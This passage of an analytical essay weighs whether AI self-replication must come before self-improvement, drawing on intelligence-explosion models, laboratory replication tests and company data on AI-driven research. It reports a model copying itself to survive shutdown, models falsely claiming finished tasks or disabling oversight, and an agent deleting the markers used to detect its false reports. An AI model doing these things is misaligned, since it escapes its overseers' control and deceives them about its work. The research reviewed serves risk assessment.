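The usual reply is that *r* already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Chips are an example. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of output, so *r* was around 5. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a similar figure for computing power per dollar. Research can become much harder and still have returns well above the dividing line. People did the research, and a better chip did not automatically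 add more engineers, so chip progress did not explode.

Thorstad recognises that many models of an intelligence explosion include diminishing returns. He replies that even a slow decline becomes large when it compounds over many cycles, and that an explosion requires returns to stay high while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude. He cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth well but had the world's population becoming infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead. The simple formula above has the same weakness. If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months, which is why Davidson and Houlden add a limit.

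He also questions how much a doubling of software improves performance. He reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Davidson and Houlden avoid part of this objection by measuring an improvement by how much it helps AI research. But they must estimate how many extra researchers a given gain in ability equals, and they call the assumptions behind that estimate speculative.

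The other main obstacle is limited computing power, since a hundred thousand AI researchers could produce more ideas than the available chips could test. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that chip supply would not keep pace with the number of AI workers, and that AI researchers would also run short of good training data. Thorstad notes that bottlenecks limit the overall speedup, since a process becomes only ten times faster if nine-tenths of it becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before.

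In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider two such bottlenecks: the months needed to train a new system from scratch and the cost of experiments. They conclude that workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden add that some improvements, such as better scaffolding, don't require training a new model.

The disagreement is largely about how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that additional researchers always help, but that each one helps less than the last. If research needs thought and computing power in fixed proportions, extra researchers don't help once all the chips are in use. The dispute is about whether the third stage, self-improvement, would have much effect. Neither side argues that an AI has to replicate itself before it can improve itself.

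### The best case for the chain

Self-replication might still lead to self-improvement in practice, even if self-improvement doesn't strictly require it. The best argument for this begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. Even if it doesn't value its own survival, it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't make paper clips once it is unplugged. Money and materials are also useful to it because they help it make paper clips.

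Each stage then leads naturally to the next. A generally intelligent AI works out that copies on other people's computers would protect it from being switched off and give it more computing power. The copies can also work as AI researchers. Because they are outside the developer's control, nobody can stop their research, and they build better versions of themselves.

Turchin's analysis gives this some support. He argues that an AI confined to its developer's computers would find it hard to get more hardware or run additional copies. He very roughly estimates that an AI that escaped might increase its hardware by a factor of a thousand or even millions.

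However, greater ability is also useful for almost any goal, so instrumental convergence gives an AI a motive to improve itself as well as to copy itself. Which it does first depends on which is easier at the time. Bostrom's imagined AI improved itself first because it did not yet have the skills to escape.

The AI also does not have to escape to have copies, because its operator can supply them. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, all running on the company's own chips. In their simple economic model, the 30-fold increase in numbers speeds up software progress by a factor of about 2.8, and the 30-fold increase in thinking speed by a factor of about 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast, although the amount of intellectual labour rises 900-fold.

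Copies scattered across other people's computers would probably add less than that, because they would have slower connections between them and would have to spend effort on hiding. Turchin notes that an AI that cooperates with its organisation may outperform one that has rebelled, because the rebel has to spend resources on escaping and hiding. The cooperative AI gets its chips, electricity and data from people who want it to succeed.

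The chain does hold in one situation. If every developer refused to let AI improve AI, or required human approval for each step, an AI trying to improve itself would have to escape first. Self-replication would then come before self-improvement because of human policy, not because self-improvement depends on the ability to self-replicate. In November 2026, Conitzer described companies as starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, so for now the leading developers' policy is closer to the opposite.

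### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Under Premise 3, a system that can copy itself *will* come to improve itself. Salib, a law professor, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. The usual argument for caution about AI is that people could build something more capable than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Salib argues that an AI deciding whether to build a more capable successor faces the same risk.

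Salib argues that an AI may fail to give its successor the same goal, because training often produces goals that differ from the intended ones. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor is better by the developers' standard, but it is a rival to the first AI because it uses up metal without bending it.

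The reasoning also applies to exact copies, and so to the second stage. If an AI's goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", then a copy's goal is to maximise the metal that the copy bends. The two would compete for metal. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system for its own actions.

Salib accepts that some AIs might still improve themselves, either because they could do so before they recognised the danger to their own goals or because they knew how to make a successor share those goals. He considers all six possible orders of these three abilities and finds one much more likely than the rest, in which AIs first recognise the danger, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn to align their successors. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

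One reply is that some improvements, such as faster chips, better tools or more knowledge, carry little risk to an AI's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, though he thinks that building it would be easier for people to notice and that a large change in speed alone might alter an AI's priorities. An AI could also make temporary copies, give them a limited task and delete them afterwards. Finally, an AI might decide that not improving itself is more dangerous, because a competitor could overtake it or its developer could replace it.

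Turchin argues that an AI trying to take power would skip recursive self-improvement if its chance of success without improvement were higher than its chance with improvement multiplied by the chance of surviving the process intact. Suppose the chance of success is 30 per cent without improvement and 50 per cent with it, but improvement has only a 50 per cent chance of leaving the AI and its goals intact. Improving first then succeeds only 25 per cent of the time, so the AI does better to stay as it is. If the chance of surviving intact rose to 80 per cent, improving first would succeed 40 per cent of the time and would be the better choice.

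The most important reply to Salib is that people, rather than the AI, may decide whether to improve it. His argument concerns an AI that acts on its own goals, and he says that people could push AI to superhuman levels without any AI wanting it. According to Conitzer, AI already handles some of the steps in creating the next model and greatly speeds up the process. Salib's conclusion is therefore limited to improvement that an AI undertakes on its own initiative. His argument still counts against premise 3, which infers that an AI will do something from the fact that it can.

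Salib infers the order in which abilities will appear by asking whether the skills needed for one are part of those needed for another. Recognising that a successor might have different goals takes some understanding of oneself and of goals. Deliberate self-improvement takes that understanding plus expertise in AI research, so he expects it to come later. Applied to the three-stage argument, the same test gives no order for self-replication and self-improvement. Self-replication requires an AI to obtain computers, move large files and avoid detection, while self-improvement requires it to find better ways of training or designing AI. Both involve programming, but an AI could be good at either one and poor at the other.

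### An order with reasons behind it

Davidson and colleagues offer an example of what a well-supported claim about order looks like. They divide AI-driven progress into three feedback loops and expect them to start in a particular sequence:

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and other software | About three months to train a new model | About 50 per cent |
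| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and produce the chips | About 65 per cent |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80 per cent |

They argue that software comes first because the work is entirely digital, and because AI companies can study their own employees' work and generate the data needed to automate it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another and the experiments are physical. Chip production comes last because it involves a huge variety of physical tasks, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly. Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, software would improve first because a new model takes less time to train than a new chip takes to reach production.

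Davidson and colleagues say that the loops could in principle occur in any order, and that only one or two of them, or none, might occur. A weak software loop would not rule out the others. They describe one scenario in which software and chip design alone do not accelerate progress, and rapid growth begins only once robots are building factories. They call their numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

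Researchers could test this order by tracking which kind of work AI takes over first and how long each round of improvement takes. The three-stage argument would need comparable reasons for putting self-replication before self-improvement, such as evidence that copying is easier to automate or that escaped copies make faster progress than copies inside a company.

In the scheme of Davidson and colleagues, the closest thing to self-replication is the last loop, where robots build factories and more robots. They point out that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, as long as raw materials last. As evidence that physical copying can be very fast, they cite fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. In their sequence, these robots arrive after AI has taken over improving its own software.

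## Laboratory tests of self-replication

An AI model is far harder to copy than a short program that prints its own text. Since 2024, several research groups have told AI agents to make a working copy of a model, or to do parts of that task, in closed test environments. More capable models generally do better, which somewhat supports the step from general intelligence to self-replication. But some of the models that succeeded were much less capable than the strongest models of their time, and none had to improve itself first.

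### The Fudan studies

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had made working copies of themselves. OpenAI and Google had already tested their own models on parts of this task and rated the risk as low. The Fudan researchers broadly followed the companies' method but tested the whole task, using two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) A closed model would not have worked, because its "copy" would still have depended on the company's servers and would have stopped if the company switched them off.

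Each model ran in scaffolding that let it type commands and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. The researchers told the system to replicate itself on the machine it was already using, then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a second, separate copy with the same functions was running at the end.

Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five. With so few trials, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in seven even if the two systems were equally good. In three of its trials, Llama did not identify what a running copy needs. Sometimes it left out the language model or started a dummy program in the model's place. Another run failed when the system shut down the program running its own model because of a suspected conflict between programs.

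The group's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), tested 32 models, from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters. This time the copy had to run in a separate virtual machine. The system had to get access to that machine, transfer its files, and start the model and the agent software. Smaller models had 40 minutes and larger ones had two hours. The researchers then sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered.

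Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The researchers report that the success rate rose from 10 to 70 per cent as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, but size explains only part of the pattern. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 30 per cent of its trials, and one with 32 billion reached 70 per cent, the same rate as a model nearly four times its size.

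The researchers measured general ability with LiveBench, a public test of coding, data analysis, mathematics, language, reasoning and instruction following. The correlation between a model's average score and its success at copying itself was 0.694, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure gives 0.48, so differences in the score account for about half of the variation in success.

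No system with an average score below 39 succeeded, and the researchers took this score as the point at which the ability emerges. The threshold is probably less sharp than it looks, because some systems below it may have been able to replicate but failed every trial. A system that copies itself in one trial in ten would fail ten trials in a row 35 per cent of the time.

### The dispute over what counts

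Critics of the Fudan work objected that the task was easy. They said it amounted to copying files, running other people's scripts and handling errors, and that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades.

The set-up of the March 2025 study partly supports them. The instructions gave the system an address and login details for obtaining the new machine, and the folder it had to copy included a script for starting the model. But the researchers provided no step-by-step guide, and they deliberately left some necessary software off the list of what to install. In one successful trial, a system tried several wrong ways of starting the model, read the error messages, searched its files and eventually found a way that worked. The researchers also tried harsher conditions, such as a target machine without basic software or with too little disk space. The system they tested still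 copied itself, at one point by deleting files already on the machine.

The more serious objection is that the studies left out obstacles a self-sustaining AI would face. Kinniment and colleagues had counted earning money and buying computing power among the abilities such an AI would need, but the Fudan systems got their machines and chips for free, and nobody was searching for the copies. On the scale of degrees of copying, the first study tested whether a system could make a working copy on a machine it already had, and the second tested whether it could move to a new machine under sheltered conditions.

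The Fudan researchers reply that earlier tests were too easy in a different way, because they asked an agent to install some other model, usually a weaker one, which could not have continued the copying. An exact copy can do whatever the original can, including making another copy. Pan and colleagues told each of their two systems to copy itself and pass the same instruction to the copy, and both succeeded at least once.

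Producing a working copy of the same system does count as self-replication. But the critics' point matters more for the three-stage argument, because premise 2 is about an AI copying itself onto machines that nobody gave it, which the Fudan tests barely address.

The researchers also suspected that the companies' scaffolding had limited their models' performance. On a well-known coding benchmark, the two open-weight models ranked on average more than ten places below the OpenAI and Google models that had done poorly in the companies' own tests. If weaker models pass one version of a test while stronger models fail another, the task design and scaffolding must affect the results a great deal, perhaps as much as the model's ability does.

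### Testing the parts separately

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several of the abilities missing from the Fudan studies. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, getting a copy running on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the copy running for a long time. It covers these with 20 families of tasks, using simulated versions of outside services where possible. One family requires the agent to open an account with a cloud provider.

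The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 task families, and the hardest versions of 9. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

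"Passed" here means that the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10

This exceeds one half once *p* is above about 6.7 per cent, so a model can pass a task that it fails about fourteen times out of fifteen. That is a sensible standard for an early warning, since a real agent might get ten attempts, but passing each task is only weak evidence that the agent could complete them all in sequence. The table shows the chance of completing a four-step job if each step has the same chance of success and the outcomes are independent.

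| Chance of success on one attempt at a step | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | Chance of completing all four steps at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 50% | 0.002% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 6% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 66% |

An agent that can retry each step succeeds much more often than the last column indicates. But while a botched installation only wastes time, a rejected identity document may get the account closed, and a clumsy attempt to take the weights may alert the people guarding them.

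Each separate task also starts from a clean state that the researchers prepared. In a full run, each step starts from whatever the previous one left behind, including unnoticed mistakes. AISI therefore concludes that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but that a model that can do them all may still be unable to replicate. The first conclusion assumes that the AI gets no help, and an accomplice with a bank account could remove the obstacle that stopped every model.

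Some scores may also understate the models' abilities. In some runs, models claimed to have finished a task they hadn't started, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Those runs count as failures but don't show that the model lacked the ability.

By May 2026, AI agents had completed the whole process of self-replication in test networks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, reported that agents had copied open-weight models onto deliberately vulnerable machines and that some copies had gone on to make more. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, called the work valuable but compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the outcome might look far less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

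### Small models on household devices

The largest models need data centres, whose owners can switch them off. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which Zhou and Freeman concluded that much smaller models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes.

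The conclusion rests on several experiments with different models. In one, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds, according to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026). At that rate, the model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up the software for one new copy, according to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The experiment shows that such hardware can run a model of this size, but not that a model could install itself there, because the researchers divided up the model themselves.

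In another experiment, a small model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. A program with one fixed method of spreading would fail at this kind of problem, so the result is some evidence that adaptivity helps.

The closest thing to a full test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). A program planted on one machine had to find the others, copy itself to them and get an AI model running on every one. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai and bigger than the small models in the study, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The smaller models could do individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence, a gap AISI had warned about.

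However, GLM-5.2 installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters on the other machines, not a copy of itself, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). This was not self-replication under the Fudan definition, which requires the copy to have the same functions as the original. Models of the installed model's size could not yet complete the sequence, so it could hardly have taken over GLM-5.2's part in the work.

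The researchers had also left the target machines without any login check. Saxton reports that they therefore describe the results as an upper bound, and quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Nolan reports harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ. Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline. His criticism is fair as a description of what the experiment demonstrated, but Zhou and Freeman's headline is mostly a forecast and needs to be judged as one.

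Open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters have been gaining about 13.7 points a year on the index of general ability used in the forecast, and at that rate they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. 虎嗅网 points out that a score on this index is not a success rate. The forecast is based on the assumption that a small model with GLM-5.2's general score would be equally good at spreading a model. That is a version of the link between general ability and self-replication that the three-stage argument depends on, so the forecast can't count as evidence for it. The Fudan correlation suggests that the assumption is reasonable but only approximate, since about half of the variation in copying had other sources.

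### How much general ability copying takes

The evidence is fairly consistent that more capable systems are better at self-replication. The Fudan tests found this correlation, and the smaller models failed on Anthropic's eight machines. The successful systems also adapted to some extent, reading error messages and changing their approach.

But copying a model takes much less general ability than the three-stage argument suggests. The 14-billion-parameter models that copied themselves in the Fudan tests were small even for 2024, and nobody would have described them as able to attempt almost any task. It is also unclear whether copying depends on general ability, or whether a specialised coding system might do just as well. Success at copying correlated almost equally with the coding score alone (0.695) and with the average of all six scores (0.694). Models that are good at coding tend to be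 good at the other subjects too, so 32 models are not enough to separate the two explanations.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) separates the intelligence needed to design a replicator from the intelligence needed to be one. Hintze asked existing models to write a program that trains a very small language model to recite the program's own text. A test environment runs the program, prompts the newly trained model for the text and runs that text as the next program. If all goes well, the cycle repeats, as in von Neumann's scheme.

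Writing such a program was hard. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Hintze ran 18 models with up to 30 billion parameters on local hardware, and none wrote a working one, although he gave some of them only one attempt. The leading models may be better at this than five out of nine suggests, because the provider's content filter blocked the request to one of the four that failed, and another was unavailable.

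The replicators themselves were tiny. The simplest had about 1.2 million parameters, more than ten thousand times fewer than the smallest model that succeeded in the Fudan tests, and could only output its own program. A capable designer, whether an AI or a person, can therefore produce a replicator that has no general intelligence. The replicator still needs an environment that runs its output, which Hintze provided.

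### Copying without being asked

In nearly all of these tests, someone told the system to copy itself or to spread a model, so the tests provide little evidence for premise 2, which also requires that the AI be inclined to copy itself.

The main exception is a trial in the March 2025 study. The researchers gave one system a notice that a new version would replace it and that the old one would shut down permanently. The notice said the reason for the upgrade was the old version's risk of self-replication. They asked the system to analyse the notice and try to keep itself running through the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. The researchers describe this as escape without explicit instructions. Nobody told the system to copy itself, but the notice had mentioned self-replication, and copying is an obvious way to keep running. The trial shows that a system may choose copying as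 a means to a goal it has been given, as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict. It doesn't show how often this would happen with an ordinary task.

AISI points to other research in which models tried to disable oversight or take their own weights, and suggests that lack of ability, more than lack of motive, may be the main barrier to replication. In its own tests, however, some models skipped parts of tasks that seemed ethically dubious. The first Fudan study found no refusals in any trial and suggests that the two models might have had no safety training on this point. If so, a model's inclination to replicate depends partly on how its developer trains it, and need not rise with intelligence.

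### From copying to improvement

Human developers had trained the models in the Fudan, AISI and Anthropic tests, and the tests did not require any model to change its own weights. Self-replication in this limited form therefore doesn't depend on self-improvement, which is compatible with the order of the stages in the argument. But the argument also needs copying to lead to improvement, and the tests provide little evidence on whether it does.

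Hintze gives a reason to doubt that copying alone will lead to improvement. Evolution needs inherited differences between parents and offspring, and copying a file of weights normally produces none. His tiny replicators did vary, because each new model sometimes made mistakes when outputting its program. In the simplest version, between 14 and 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mistake in the rest was fatal. Other versions could survive some changes and improved under selection. But a system that copied its weights perfectly would produce no such variation, so its descendants would be no more capable than the original unless something else changed them.

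Spreading could also give an AI more computing power for research, but household devices would supply very little. Two million of them would have roughly the power of 40 high-end data-centre chips, according to 虎嗅网.

The best sign of a link between self-replication and self-improvement comes from Anthropic's study. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up the software rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. Later copies did better because of what earlier ones had learned. But the gain was in one task, and it was stored in the notes; the model's weights did not change. A single agent that repeated the task and kept its own notes might have improved just as much.

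## Experiments and company records on AI improving AI

AI systems were improving themselves, in limited ways, years before researchers tested whether a model could copy itself. AI companies now use AI for much of the work of building their next models. Both kinds of improvement have happened on computers that people supplied and could switch off, which is strong evidence that self-improvement does not need self-replication first. The extent of the improvement is harder to judge because the companies measure it differently and keep some of the best evidence secret.

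### Three systems that improve themselves

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) gives three examples of what people call self-improvement. The systems differ in how much of themselves they can change.

The oldest example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games to study. For each position, its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, which usually produces a better move than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way, and training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search's choices and the actual result. The slightly better network then improves the search in the next games.

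AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Training changed only its weights. People had designed the network, the search and the training procedure, and AlphaZero could not work on any of these because it could only choose moves. Its gains levelled off once its play was very strong.

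AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better versions of a computer program. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini language models then suggest edits. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each edited program, stores the better ones, and includes some of them in the input for the models' next suggestions.

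AlphaEvolve also improved some of the programs in Google's own AI infrastructure. Google DeepMind reported that it sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Because Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, faster Gemini training can help to produce a better AlphaEvolve. But at 1 per cent a round, this loop hardly accelerates. After ten rounds, training would still take about 90 per cent as long as at the start, and each round would take months because it requires a new model.

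The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, comes closest to rewriting itself. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI started with a simple coding agent. The agent reads records of tasks it has failed, proposes a change to its own software and makes it in a copy. The copy then attempts a set of programming tasks. Copies that still work go into an archive, and the procedure picks agents from the archive to modify next. It is more likely to pick agents with high scores, but it can also pick weaker ones.

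Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents' changes to themselves included better tools for viewing and editing files. To find out whether self-modification mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and the best score reached only about 39 per cent. So a little over a third of the gain came from agents that had become better at modifying agents, which is recursive improvement on a small scale. One agent, whose task was to stop false reports of tool use, removed the markers that the researchers relied on to detect them.

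| System | What it changes | What people fixed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The weights of its network | Rules, network design, search, training procedure | From random play to beating Stockfish |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including some that help to train Gemini | Problems, scoring programs, the language models during a run | 1 per cent off Gemini's training time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around its language model | The language model, the tests, the selection procedure | From 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench |

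None of these systems has general intelligence as the three-stage argument uses the term. AlphaZero is the clearest case, since it can only play board games. The other two use a general-purpose language model for only one kind of work. Because they rely on that model, they don't show that a system could improve its own code without a broadly trained component.

None of these systems copies itself onto new machines. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes modified copies of its software, much as Turchin expected a self-improving AI to do, but it does so in an isolated environment that the researchers provided.

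### How much of the research AI does

Company records from 2026 cover a much larger process, in which thousands of agents and their human colleagues build the next model together. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

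Staff reported a smaller effect. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in the company's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and how hard it is for people to judge how much AI helps them.

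Eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research. Suppose people spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and that research requires the two in fixed proportions. If writing code took no time, people could do twice as much of the other work, and they would need only twice as much code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has used a model of this kind to estimate what the eightfold rise implies. The rise doesn't fit fixed proportions. Perhaps researchers now build several versions of something when they would once have thought hard about which one to build. AI may also have sped up the other work, or much of the extra code may be worth little.

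Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure directly AI's share of the work of developing AI. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August. The figure had been under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

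*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

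One weakness of the index is that Anthropic's own model did the rating. Another is that it depends on a cut-off. If Claude's part in many tasks grew from just below "leads" to just above it, the index would jump even though the work had changed only a little. The rise since February is probably real, but it doesn't show that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reported that in mid-August the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. It also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents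 finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures measure how long agents run, including time spent on work that produces nothing useful.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. The company estimates that in October, without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

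For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Both reports cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and those choices changed during the year. Such a change could raise the success rate even if the agents did not improve. Suppose agents succeed at 60 per cent of one kind of task and 15 per cent of another. If the first kind's share of delegated tasks rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the overall success rate rises from 24 to 46.5 per cent. The agents almost certainly did improve between March and October, because they also did better on other tests, but some of the rise in their reported success rate may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

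### Where agents succeed and where they fail

OpenAI's agents are much better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). A researcher who handed the checks to agents would still have to write much of the inference code.

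AI does best when somebody else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, its best model made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how slow the starting code was, and real training runs have far less waste to remove, but the models can be compared fairly because they all started from the same code.

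Another Anthropic experiment left more of the decisions to AI. The research problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring system. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

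Anthropic also tested a skill closer to what senior researchers do, which is choosing what to do next in a messy investigation. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. With so few cases, each figure could be off by about eight percentage points.

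Anthropic had picked moments when the person went wrong, so these scores don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On 127 other moments, when the person's next move was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

METR's tests show the same contrast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of an AI researcher's job. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models in mathematics and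 coding by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check, but this is harder to do for choosing a research direction because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

More code and more completed tasks matter for the three-stage argument only if they lead to better models sooner. The most detailed evidence on whether they do is about Anthropic.

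In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

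The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

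When METR analyses the data in other ways, it gets estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

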